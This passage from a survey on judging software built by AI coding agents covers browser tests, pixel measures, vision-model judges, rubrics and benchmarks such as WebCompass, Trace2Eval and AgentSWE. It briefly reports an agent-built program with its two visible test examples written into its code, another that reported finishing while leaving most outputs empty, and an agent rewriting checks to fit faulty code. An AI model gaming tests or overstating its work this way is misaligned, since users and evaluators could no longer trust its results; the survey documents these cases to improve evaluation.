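| Browser agent with written tests | $0.26 per application for AppEvalPilot (2025), about $2 for Vibe Code Bench (November 2026) | Same goals, but the clicks may differ | The listed tests, for every program | High, apart from details such as sign-in or starting data |
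| Free exploration | Up to two hours per game in WebGameBench | Both the checks and the clicks may differ | Can follow up surprises, but may skip requirements | High |
| Replay | At most 200 seconds of play in GameCraft-Bench, plus the judge | Same input every time | Only what the builder recorded | Free design, but the builder must supply recordings |

When Luo and colleagues had their judge score the same recordings ten times, the average scores barely changed, with standard deviations of 0.005 or less. But if the coding agent recorded its game again, it might show different parts of the game, and the score could change much more.

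Written tests carried out by a browser agent seem the best compromise for comparing models on most web applications, because the same tests apply to every program and the builder can design the interface freely. Scripts are better where the request naturally specifies the details, as when one program has to exchange data with another. Free exploration is useful for finding faults that nobody thought to list, and replayed input is useful for games that demand quick reactions.

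An evaluator can also combine these methods by having a browser agent navigate an application once and save its clicks as a script. The script could then repeat the same test on the same files without running the agent again, which would help check whether a surprising result was the agent's mistake. It would be of little use for the next model's application, though, because the buttons will probably be in different places.

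## Judging what is on the screen: pixel measures, vision models and usability

Operating a program gives the evaluator screenshots or video, which can reveal faults that produce no error message, such as a menu that covers the text beneath it. A calculation on the pixels can detect an empty screen, but detecting most other visual faults requires a vision-language model or a person. A page that looks fine to both can still be hard to use.

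### Measures that need no model

Frame entropy measures how varied the pixels in a picture are. If p is the share of pixels with a particular color, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over all the colors in the frame. A blank frame has only one color, so p is 1 and H is 0. If 90% of the pixels have one color and 10% another, H is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits.

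A simple measure of motion is the average change between two frames:

M = (1/N) × Σ |bᵢ(t+1) − bᵢ(t)|

Here N is the number of pixels and bᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Both are standard definitions, used here for illustration. OpenGame-Bench's Visual Usability score also uses entropy and motion, but Jiang and colleagues may calculate them differently.

These measures are fast and repeatable, and they reliably detect a completely blank or frozen screen, but they are poor guides to anything else. An error page whose black text covers a tenth of a white screen has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and a working to-do page could easily have the same entropy. Entropy also doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so scrambling a screenshot into noise leaves its entropy unchanged.

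Motion is also easy to misread. Clouds can drift across the background of a game whose controls don't work, while a working chess game stays still until somebody moves. The movement of a small object also barely changes M. If the player is a white square of 20 by 20 pixels on a black screen of 800 by 600, a jump to a new place completely changes 800 of the 480,000 pixels, so M is about 0.0017. If the whole screen instead brightens by 1% of the full range, M is 0.01, six times as much, so a threshold high enough to filter out the brightening would also filter out the player's movement.

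Comparing the frames just before and after an action is more informative. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (Gao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2026) does this with perceptual hashes, short strings of bits that are similar for similar pictures. It treats two screens as the same if their hashes are within four bits of each other, and records the share of clicks that left the screen the same. The dead Add button would raise that share, but so would a click that missed a working button. A click that added a single line of small text might also raise it, because the hash leaves out fine detail.

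The benchmark in *HTMLCure* (2026) includes similar before-and-after checks in its browser scripts, along with checks that particular elements are visible. It uses a VLM only to judge visual design.

### Comparing the screen with a design

If there is a reference picture of the intended result, a program can measure how closely the page matches it. A reference exists when the agent has to copy a screenshot or a Figma design, or repair a page whose correct version is known. A one-line request for a to-do page has no reference, and many different pages could satisfy it.

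The simplest method compares the two pictures pixel by pixel, but it heavily penalizes a good copy that sits a few pixels too low. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. It tolerates a slight change in overall brightness but is still sensitive to shifts.

CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, works differently. It turns each picture into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects what the picture shows. The usual similarity score for two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

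similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. CLIP can identify two pages as online shops even if their layouts differ, but a wrong price or a missing button may hardly change a page's vector.

An experiment in game testing shows the problem with relying on general resemblance. Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, asked a VLM whether game frames contained bugs. They then used CLIP to find old bug reports with similar screenshots and gave these to the model. Precision, the share of flagged frames with a real bug, fell from 0.50 to between 0.35 and 0.46, depending on which model made the final decision. The old screenshots often looked similar to the new frames, but their reports described unrelated bugs.

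### What the judge receives

A VLM judge gets instructions, often with the original request, and may see one screenshot, screenshots taken before and after each action, or a video. Many models accept video only as a series of still frames. For *VideoGameQA-Bench* (2025), Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues gave most of the commercial models they tested one frame per second.

Sampling at a fixed rate misses brief faults. If a character disappears once for a fifth of a second, at a random moment, the chance of catching it at one frame per second is 20%. At two frames per second, the rate in GameCraft-Bench, the chance is 40%. Stills also make it hard to tell whether a movement was smooth or jerky.

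An alternative is to use keyframes, the frames that a video file stores as complete pictures, while most of the others are stored as changes. Lu, Senchenko and colleagues extracted the keyframes from 41 hours of automated test footage of an Electronic Arts shooting game, which reduced about 4.3 million frames to 19,738, or roughly one every 7.5 seconds. In the team's earlier work on the same game, keyframes captured 98.79% of the bugs, so most of those bugs must have stayed on the screen for a while or coincided with a large visual change.

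The wording of the instructions matters too. Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, first asked GPT-4 for at least two problems under each of ten design principles. Some of its answers were compliments, for example that the icons were intuitive. The researchers then required a reason and severity rating for each problem, and told the model that the screenshots were in the order a user would see them.

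Judges also use different scales. Some give a yes or no, and others a mark out of 10. Gao and colleagues ask for a usability score from 0 to 100, which the model initially bases on its estimate of how likely a user is to complete the tasks the model tried. A finer scale can separate two pages that would both get a yes, but a difference as small as 71 versus 74 may not be meaningful.

### How many visual faults models find

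VideoGameQA-Bench, from May 2025, tests models on screenshots and videos from more than 800 games. The simplest question is whether an image or video contains a glitch, such as a hand passing through an apple. GPT-4o answered correctly for 82.8% of 1,000 images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78.1% of 1,000 videos. The best scores were much lower on questions about details, at 53.0% for the properties of objects, such as a character's pose, and 40.0% for interface elements such as charts and menus. When models had to compare two versions of a scene and ignore permitted changes, such as different weather, the best score was 45.2%.

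Gemma 3 labeled almost every image faulty, so it found all the glitches but recognized fewer than 2% of the clean images as clean. False alarms matter even more in practice, because most frames of a working game have no fault.

In Lu, Senchenko and colleagues' footage, GPT-4.1 mini flagged 2,002 frames, and about half of them contained a real bug. A human tester could review that many frames, and many of the bugs would otherwise have gone unseen. But if an automatic score deducted points for every flagged frame, about half of the deductions would be wrong. The footage was also fairly easy, since 47% of the detections in a sample were error messages that the test system had printed on screen, which ordinary text recognition could have found.

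Vision models miss some faults unless they have a clean image for comparison. *RefGlitch-Bench* (Yu, Wiens and colleagues, 2026) added five kinds of glitch to a game and tested models on 500 faulty and 500 clean frames. GPT-5 found only 34% of the faulty frames when given each one alone, but 64% when also given a clean frame from the same scene, with almost no loss of precision. In one case, it reported that nothing was missing from a robot that had lost an arm, but detected the missing arm when given the clean frame. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 61% to 98%, but it flagged so many harmless differences as faults that its accuracy fell.

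People had chosen these clean frames by hand. The gains were smaller when an automatic method chose the frames from earlier in the same video. On real gameplay footage, the automatic method flagged 71% of the clean frames as faulty. It would also help little with a newly built game whose robot never had a second arm, because no earlier frame would show one.

Whether something is a fault can also depend on the game. In *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a boat flying through the sky, which is a physics error in one game and intended in another. They asked models to find the glitches in 5,238 videos, describe them and identify when they occurred. The best unaided model scored only 26% on F1, which combines precision and recall, though the commercial models they tested were already old.

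The newest results come from Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GUITestScape*, who tested recent models on 508 defects in 61 Android apps. The defects came from real bug reports. Some are visible in a single screenshot, and others appear only in the app's response to an action. The table shows the share of defects that each system reported in one attempt:

| System | Garbled text, broken icons | Overlaps, misalignment | All defects, including interaction |
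|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.1% | 53.6% | 57.0% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 65.2% | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without a coding harness | 51.1% | 43.6% | 47.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra without a coding harness | 56.4% | 46.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without a coding harness | 46.7% | 30.2% | 36.4% |

The three coding agents in the study reached the right part of the app in 94% of cases on average but reported only 51% of the defects, so navigation was not the main difficulty. Sometimes an agent mistook a real defect for its own error. Layout faults were harder to recognize than garbled text, probably because sensible layouts vary from app to app.

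These agents had to notice defects without knowing what to look for. A judge with a rubric that lists overlapping text as a defect has an easier job and may well do better. Chen and colleagues also added a dedicated checking step to an agent running Seed-1.8, which raised the share of defects it reported from 40.6% to 71.0%.

### WebCompass: no score without evidence

*WebCompass* tries to make a judge's visual and functional scores easier to check. It has 1,526 tasks in which models build, edit or repair web pages. For the 326 building tasks, the judge is Claude Code with control of a browser, and it works in four stages:

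1. A model writes a checklist from the request, with the steps to perform, the expected results and the marks for each item. The checklist then stays fixed, so the judge can't adapt it to what it finds.
2. The judge carries out the steps and saves screenshots, page contents and error logs.
3. It writes a small JavaScript test for each item. If the test can't find a button because the agent gave it another identifier, the judge may change how the test looks for the button, but not what should happen after the click.
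4. It scores each item for whether the page runs, whether it does what the request specified, and how good the design is. Any score without a screenshot, test result or log to support it is void.

The last rule lets a person check a doubtful score, and it should stop a judge from awarding marks for a feature it never tried. The judge can still misinterpret the evidence. For example, it could attach a screenshot full of overlapping text and still give the design a high mark, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such oversights are common.

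WebCompass's scoring also has the odd effect of treating a failed item as more complete when it is worth fewer marks. It combines the items with a harmonic mean, which lowers the score for uneven work. A single zero would make the harmonic mean zero, so the formula replaces each zero with one mark. A page that gets 10, 10 and 0 out of 10 on three items therefore scores 25%, whereas an ordinary average would be 67%. A failed item worth ten marks counts as 10% complete, but one worth two marks counts as 50% complete.

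In scores from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 came first overall with 67.4 out of 100, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 66.7. The paper describes visual quality as the weakest area for all ten models in both building and editing. The published scores support this for editing, but in building tasks design was the weakest area only for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The other eight models scored lower on implementing what the request specified than on design.

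To choose a judge, the researchers compared three Claude models with human graders on 200 samples. On building tasks, Opus 4.5's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.93, Sonnet 4.5's at 0.88 and Haiku 4.5's at 0.76. Grading one task cost $4.66 with Opus and $1.02 with Haiku. These correlations cover whole tasks, so the match on design alone could be weaker.

### Visual appeal, accessibility and usability

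A page can be attractive without being easy to use, and vice versa. The international standard ISO 9241-11 defines usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular setting. *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition.

For the to-do page, effectiveness could be the share of people who manage to add a task and tick it off, efficiency could be the time or number of clicks they need, and satisfaction could be how they rate the experience. All three depend on the users, since a page that suits a programmer with a large monitor may be much harder for somebody with poor eyesight and a small phone. Visual usability scores in the evaluations of coding agents are much narrower because they assess only the screen.

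Automated accessibility checks measure some of the conditions for usability directly. One is the contrast between text and background:

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the luminance of the lighter color and L₂ that of the darker one, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines require a contrast of at least 4.5 for ordinary text at the level most organizations aim for. If the pale grey text on the to-do page has the color code #BBBBBB, its luminance is about 0.50 and its contrast with white is 1.9, so it fails.

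Other checks look for images without text descriptions, form fields without labels, and invalid page structure, all of which can cause problems for people who use screen readers. WebCompass includes some of these faults in its repair tasks, along with poor contrast and overlapping text. Its fault types are based on a study of more than 200 pages and bug reports from real projects.

These checks take little compute and give exact results, but they cover only what a rule can express. A program can confirm that a picture has a description but can't easily determine whether it is useful. A page can also pass every check and still confuse people about where to click.

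### Usability problems found by models and by people

Before testing a product with users, companies often ask experts to inspect it against a list of principles, such as keeping users informed and making errors easy to undo. This is called a heuristic evaluation. Two 2025 studies gave this task to a model and got very different results.

Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-4 with five experienced evaluators on two mobile apps. The model found 73% and 77% of the known issues, while the five people together found 57% and 63%. The model was particularly good at detecting inconsistent layout, and its performance stayed steady from task to task while the people's declined. It was weaker on problems that involved several screens.

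Guerino and colleagues gave GPT-4o 20 screenshots from a website about mineral production. Three experts had previously found 66 issues on the site, and GPT-4o found only 21.2% of them. The researchers classed 24.3% of the issues it reported as false positives, often because they were guesses about behavior that a screenshot can't show.

Part of the difference comes from how the two teams counted. Guerino and colleagues used the experts' list as the standard, so the 27 further issues that GPT-4o found don't raise its 21.2%. The studies also used different products and prompts. In both studies, models were better at judging what a single screen shows than what happens as a person moves through the software. Both used models that are now well out of date. An agent that operates the software could also avoid some of the problems with still pictures.

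*UXBench* (2026) has each model explore an interface and write a usability report. A fixed repair agent then acts on the report, and a fixed scorer measures whether the interface has improved. This compares models by how useful their advice is, without relying on an expert's list, but the result depends on how well the scorer recognizes an improvement.

Experts are not users either, and *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's predicted clicks with people's. It used 12 first-click tests, in which people see a picture of a page and choose where they would click to do a given task. The tests came from real companies and other organizations, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks. The model's most popular choice matched people's in 71% of tasks, but the overall pattern of clicks differed significantly in 53%. People chose an average of 9.0 different elements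 per task, compared with 5.4 for the model.

The clicks the model left out are often the most useful ones to a designer. Some people misread a label and clicked something with a similar name, or gave up and looked for a contact page. If a fifth of users get lost like this, the page has a serious problem even if the most popular choice is correct. People also explained their clicks by referring to their own experience, while the model's explanations were generic. GPT-5.2 was not meaningfully better, with or without reasoning. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which sells user-testing software and so has an interest in the result.

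User tests also measure time and satisfaction, and an agent's session can't replace them for either. Gao and colleagues' agents took about five seconds per step because of processing, so their speed doesn't indicate how long a person would need.

### Public votes on generated web pages

Public arenas such as WebDev Arena let anyone judge web pages that models have built. A visitor enters a request, two unnamed models each build a page, and the visitor picks the better one. The arena turns the votes into ratings, often on a scale where the expected share of votes for model A against model B is

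1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the votes.

These votes measure which page visitors prefer, including matters of taste that are hard to put in a rubric. They are relative, so one of two broken pages can still win. They also tend to favor what is visible at once, such as a striking design, because visitors have to try the controls to find a dead button. Visitors choose their own requests, which may differ from what a business needs, and they usually aren't the people who would use the finished software.

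Gao and colleagues ran their own small arena under better conditions. They recruited 17 people with a background in design and asked them which website in each pair was more usable. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on each pair and clicked about five times. That is enough to notice a confusing menu, but probably not to discover that a shopping basket empties when the page reloads.

Even these participants often disagreed. On pairs that several of them had judged, their agreement was only 0.308 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does. The two websites in each pair came from the same model and the same prompt, so many were probably of similar quality. Public arenas compare different models, which should make some choices easier, but a single vote is still weak evidence, so a ranking needs many votes.

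Models were poor at predicting the designers' choices, with GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2.5 doing about as well as random guessing. They did little better on pairs in which a coding agent had deliberately damaged one of the websites, for example by removing feedback after a click. The labels for these pairs were imperfect too. Three of the researchers inspected a sample without knowing which websites were damaged, and all three judged the damaged version less usable in only 75% of cases.

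## Comparing the program with what was asked for

A page can load without errors, respond to every click and look good, and still not be what the user asked for. To find out whether it is, an evaluator has to break the request into separate statements about the program and check each one. If the statements leave out something the user wanted, or add something the user didn't, the score will be wrong however carefully the evaluator checks them.

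### From a request to a score

Suppose the user who asked for the to-do page adds: "Please keep my tasks when I close the page, give it a dark theme and make it fit my phone." An evaluator can turn the whole request into a score in six steps:

1. Extract the requirements, so that each can succeed or fail separately.
2. Make each one observable by describing an action and the result that should follow.
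3. Give each one a weight for its importance.
4. Run the program and collect evidence, such as screenshots from before and after a click.
5. Give each requirement a verdict, usually 1 if the program meets it and 0 if it doesn't.
6. Combine the verdicts:

score = Σ(weight × verdict) / Σ weight

Here are five requirements for the page, with invented verdicts for two programs:

| Requirement | What to do and what should happen | Weight | Program A | Program B |
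|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Type "Buy milk" and press Add: the task appears in the list | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ticking off | Tick the task: the page shows it as done | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping tasks | Close the page and reopen it: the task is still there | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dark theme | Look at the page: light text on a dark background | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Phone | Open the page in a narrow window: nothing runs off the side | 1 | 0 | 1 |

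The weights add up to 11. Program A scores 9/11, or 82%, and Program B scores 8/11, or 73%.

Another evaluator might regard keeping the tasks as an extra and give it a weight of 1. The weights then add up to 9, so A scores 7/9, or 78%, and B scores 8/9, or 89%. With a weight of 2, the programs tie at 80%. The user never said how much each requirement mattered, so which program ranks higher depends on the evaluator's guess about the weight of one requirement.

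The requirements also depend on each other. If the Add button doesn't work, nobody can tick off a task or check whether it is still there after reopening the page, so a program with a single wrong identifier loses 9 of the 11 points. That may be fair, since the page is useless, but a reader could infer from the score that the program has three separate faults when it has only one.

Some graders don't add every result into one total. *VeriCUA* (2026), which checks whether agents have completed tasks in existing applications, marks each requirement as mandatory for success or as an additional check. It also allows the verdict "unknown" for requirements that the grader couldn't test.

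### What extraction can lose or add

Real requests often leave out details. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) collected 369 requests for web applications from an internal Tencent site where people compare models. Half were no longer than 105 characters, and human reviewers considered 63.4% of the requests not fully specified.

Some of the missing information is so ordinary that people don't think to mention it. The user of the to-do page probably expects it to ignore an empty task. Agents often miss such expectations. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 everyday requests with unstated constraints, such as privacy or accessibility needs, that an agent could discover by looking around. The best model passed 48.3% of them. These weren't programming tasks, but a model that extracts requirements from a software request could easily overlook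 similar constraints.

A request can also have several valid readings. "Let me tick tasks off when they're done" could mean that a finished task gets a line through it, moves to another list or disappears. A test that requires a line through the text would fail the other two designs, which are also reasonable. A test that only requires the page to show the task as done would accept more designs, but would probably still fail a page that removes the task.

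Invented requirements are the opposite problem. In *VeriCUA*'s example, a request to save a note doesn't say where the application keeps its notes. A model that writes the requirements without looking at the application may assume a folder that doesn't exist. *VeriCUA* therefore inspects the application first and treats the folder it finds as a place to look for evidence, not as something the user asked for.

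*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) names several such faults, including "misaligned or rigid" for criteria that add arbitrary constraints. It also shows that a rubric can miss the request even when each criterion is reasonable. Its example of a bad rubric for a 200-word email with a subject line gives 10 points for a professional tone and 5 for correct grammar and spelling, but none for the length or the subject line.

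Requirements that the request implies without stating are the hardest to classify. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) divides a correct program's behavior into what the request states, what the request and the project's documentation together imply, and incidental choices that the request leaves open. A fair check covers only the stated and implied behavior. In one DeepSWE task, a user can send output to a file by writing its name after a colon, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The reference solution also handles file names that contain a colon. Many agents' patches don't, and *TestJack* treats this as a gap in the request rather than a fault in the patches.

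They used this distinction to audit 4,487 patches that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. An agent lists the requirements in the request and writes a test for each one that the patch seems to violate. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent rejects any test that goes beyond the request. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing patches violated a requirement. Counting them as failures would lower the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

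For DeepSWE alone, the figure was 43.5%, far above the false positive rate of 0.3% that pakodas reported for the same benchmark. Much of the difference probably comes from how thoroughly each audit checked for violated requirements. The results also depend on which implied behavior counts as required. In a version of the audit that took less work, Yao and colleagues ran each test they had found on every other patch for the same task. The share of DeepSWE patches that failed rose to 64.0%, but the individual audits had confirmed only about half of these failures. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified requests.

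### Lists from models, from people and from a fixed specification

A model can compile a checklist for every new request at little cost. In *WebCraftBench*, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each write a checklist, Claude merges them by majority vote, and people review the result. The 369 requests produced 5,088 criteria, between 2 and 77 per request. Voting should remove a requirement that one model invented, but it will also remove a valid one that only one model found.

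Liu and colleagues hide the finished checklist from the agent that explores the application, so that it doesn't look only for the listed features. A separate judge later searches the recorded pages and screenshots, and must cite evidence from the run for every verdict.

People can list criteria that matter in practice but that a model might not infer from the request, as the maintainers did for FrontierCode. But these lists are expensive and hard to replace when the tasks change. *Trace2Eval* reduces the cost by asking people for general criteria that apply to every task.

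A specification fixed in advance removes most disputes about what the user meant. *WebGameBench* gives the coding agent and the evaluator the same specification, so neither can reinterpret the task. It bases these specifications on game ideas and real user requests, removing features such as accounts and advertising and writing out the rest in full. Because this interpretation is done before the agent starts, the scores show how well an agent follows a detailed specification, but are only weak evidence of how well it would understand a request like "make me a game like Tetris".

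### Trace2Eval: criteria from people's own reasons

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, started from 20,000 anonymized sessions between users and coding agents in June and July 2026, of which 14,603 concerned code. They selected 129 tasks and recreated the user's files and software as they were before each session. An agent then attempts the user's original request in the recreated environment.

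To find out what people care about, the researchers analyzed the reasons that human reviewers had written for preferring one agent's output to another's. Whether the requested functions were there came up in 58.5% of these explanations, whether the program ran in 33.8%, and error handling in 26.2%. Experts used the results to settle on 11 criteria in three groups, and gave accuracy 50% of the weight, code quality 35% and user experience 15%. They also gave every criterion a priority within its group. If λ is the weight of the group and r the priority of the criterion, the final weight is

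w = λ × r / Σr

where the sum covers all the criteria in the group. Robustness, for example, has a priority of 20 in the code quality group, where the priorities add up to 70, so its weight is 0.35 × 20/70, or 10%.

The researchers didn't use the frequencies as weights, because people may rarely mention a fault that is serious when it occurs. The experts instead considered how much each kind of defect would affect someone's work. Two people scored a set of programs from 0 to 2 on every criterion, and a third settled the final scores. The researchers then revised the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to the final ones, but the judge's agreement with people still varied by criterion.

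The criterion with the largest weight, 22.5%, is whether the program implements what the user asked for. The judge scores this and six other criteria by reading the code, and together the seven make up 60% of the score. For the to-do page, a judge could find `addTask` in the code and give full marks for the requirement, while the button that does nothing would affect only the criteria that involve running the program.

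One case from the study shows why those other criteria are needed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro built a workflow-management application with a working server and the code to call it, but the user interface was only a placeholder. After feedback based on the rubric, the model added pages, forms and navigation, and the grades for interaction and presentation rose from 0 to 2.

### SpecGuardBench: checks that demand too much

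Once the requirements are clear, someone must write checks for them. In October 2026, *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents write these checks. Each of its 291 tasks contains one requirement from a feature description in a Python project, the project's code and a correct reference implementation. The agent writes the checks and the inputs to run them on.

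Zhong and colleagues then run the checks on the reference, on a version that violates the requirement, and on alternative versions that satisfy it but differ in other ways. The checks are faithful only if they reject the faulty version (detecting the violation) and accept all the others (raising no false alarms).

One requirement comes from astropy, an astronomy library. A function must raise an error if it receives anything other than a string, a cosmology object or the empty value `None`. The faulty version also accepts numbers, and the project's own tests don't catch this. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a check that is faithful to the requirement. It requires an error for numbers and other forbidden values, but no particular result for permitted ones, because the requirement doesn't specify one.

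| Agent | Detected the violation | False alarms | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks, and detection was 11 to 22 points higher than faithfulness. The gap comes from false alarms, which occur when a check tests for more than the requirement specifies. An evaluation that counted only detected faults would put GPT-5.6 Sol well ahead of GLM-5.3, although their checks were about equally faithful.

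The false alarms are less serious than they sound, because each alternative version breaks a neighboring requirement of the same feature. When a check rejects one, the fault is usually real but counted against the wrong requirement. On a sample of 100 tasks, three of the four agents rejected the fully correct reference in at most 4% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected it in 15%. In a weighted score, the main harm would be deducting points more than once for the same fault.

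A more serious weakness appeared when the researchers gave the agents the faulty version as the reference. Faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 points, even though the agents were told to follow the written requirement, not the code. Claude Opus 5 detected only 33% of the violations, down from 66%, and its checks rejected the correct implementation in 31% of tasks. When its checks conflicted with the code, it usually changed the checks. GPT-5.6 Sol usually treated the code as wrong, so it still detected 78% of the violations, but its checks rejected the correct implementation in 29% of tasks. An evaluator that lets a model read an application before writing the checks runs the same risk of accepting whatever the application does.

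### Meeting the examples but not the requirement

Customers often explain what they want with an example or two. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what coding agents do with such examples. The software they build is itself an agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or repairs bugs. In 10 tasks the coding agent builds it from scratch, in 10 others it adds features to an existing product, and in another five the goal is a higher score on an existing benchmark.

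For each of the first 20 tasks, the coding agent sees the written requirement and two example cases, which it can use to test its work and get feedback. The grader then runs the finished software on six unseen cases, which cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. A judge scores each run against a weighted rubric derived from the requirement, and a run that crashes, takes too long or produces nothing readable scores zero.

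DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best average for new software, 19.1 out of 100, and tied with GPT-5.5 for the best average for added features, 31.6. Eleven of the 50 attempts to create new software scored at least 90 on the visible examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of those 11 programs simply had the two examples written into its code.

The examples were still useful. In a smaller experiment, software for translating PDFs scored zero in all three attempts when the coding agent had no examples, and averaged 34.3 when it had two. Adding two more examples did not improve the score further. A lack of running time was not the main problem either. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the 10 new agents with two and a half times as long for each case, the agents averaged 70.3 on the visible examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases.

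Some software ran without errors but didn't produce what was asked for. An addition to OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation for code, reported that it had finished but left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every hidden case. A grader that checked only whether the program ran and returned a readable file would have accepted it.

These percentages are also hard to interpret without their rubrics. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.7 on *AgentSWE*'s new software and 86.2 on *Trace2Eval*. The tasks and harnesses differ, and the scores also measure different things. *Trace2Eval* applies the same broad criteria to every program, while *AgentSWE* tests specific behaviors that are stated in the requirement but not illustrated by the examples.

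### Scoring a patch without running it

Wang and colleagues also had a model review the source code of the new agents. Excluding the weakest coding model, agents that scored zero when run averaged 44.2 for their code, and those that scored above zero averaged 45.8. The code review therefore showed almost nothing about whether an agent worked.

Reading the code works better for small changes to existing projects. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for projects that lack good tests or are hard to set up. An agent explores the project as it was before the change and writes a rubric, a list of criteria weighted from 1 to 3. A judge then sees only the request, the rubric and the changed lines, and marks each criterion as met or not. The score is the weighted share of criteria met, as for the to-do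 page. Writing a rubric costs about $0.25, and judging a change costs half a cent.

The researchers scored 7,291 patches by 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified and compared the results with the tests. They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a single task, it is the chance that a randomly chosen patch that passed the tests has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that failed, with ties counting as half:

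AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose three patches passed, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two failed, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5. Pairing each passing patch with each failed one makes six pairs. The passing patches with 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both failed ones, so four pairs are in the right order. The passing patch with 0.5 scores lower than one failed patch and ties with the other, and the tie counts as half a pair. The AUROC is therefore 4.5/6, or 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

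The mean AUROC was 0.826 over the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches. The score ordered the patches perfectly in 27% of these tasks and did no better than chance in 9%.

Gerek and colleagues also ranked the 15 systems by the average score of their failing patches alone. This ranking almost matched the ranking by test pass rate, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968, where 1 means identical rankings. Systems that passed more tests therefore also tended to fail less badly. This makes the strongest systems' patches the hardest to judge, because their passing and failing patches have closer scores. On average, passing patches scored 0.480 higher than failing ones for the weakest system, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest.

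The absolute scores are less reliable than the rankings. The original human patches averaged only 0.814, and 9.4% of them scored below 0.5. When the agent wrote a new rubric for the same task, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average, so scores from different rubrics aren't directly comparable.

The judge also missed some serious defects when reading patches. It gave one astropy patch a score of 0.943 even though it contained a wrongly indented line that stopped the library from loading. A syntax checker would have found this error, but other faults appear only with certain inputs or when the program runs with its other components. The judge's scores were inconsistent too. Four Django patches made the same effective change to a default setting and no other changes, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

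In other cases, the rubric was more accurate than the tests. Another Django patch fixed the reported problem but broke the grouping of results when a programmer sorted them explicitly. The patch passed the tests but scored 0.083 on the rubric, which had a criterion for this behavior. However, it also lost points on other criteria that were doubtful.

### Multiplying test success by instruction following

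A single score can also combine tests with criteria for the code. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) does this for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Its 100 tasks come from large changes that human programmers made to open-source projects. Each change involved 92 files on average.

Ordinary tests check that the program still works. Fixed rules, about 81 per task, then search the code for old patterns that should be gone and new ones that should have appeared. The researchers used a model to remove rules that enforced arbitrary choices, such as the exact name of a new class. The final score is a product:

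alignment = PASS × share of rules satisfied

Like a build gate, PASS is 1 if the tests show no significant new failures and 0 otherwise. With a detailed description of the refactoring, GPT-5.2 satisfied 89.0% of the rules on average and passed the tests in 76.0% of tasks, giving it an alignment score of 69.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 32.1%, largely because it passed the tests in only 43.0% of tasks. Newer models have replaced both.

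In another test, the agents received only a general area to improve, described in about 38 characters, and GPT-5.2's score fell to 7.9%. The score rose to 15.1% when the model wrote a plan first, and to 20.6% when it wrote several plans and a judge with access to the human programmer's solution picked the closest one.

Some of this drop reflects poor work, such as one agent's workaround to avoid updating hundreds of lines. But a short request to improve part of a program has many good answers. The rules accept only the one the human programmer chose, so the score measures agreement with that choice, as Thillen and colleagues acknowledge.

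### Intent that only the requester can settle

How well these methods can check an intention depends mostly on where the information about it is:

| Where the intention is | Example for the to-do page | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| In the request, about behavior | Pressing Add puts the task in the list | Run the page and look |
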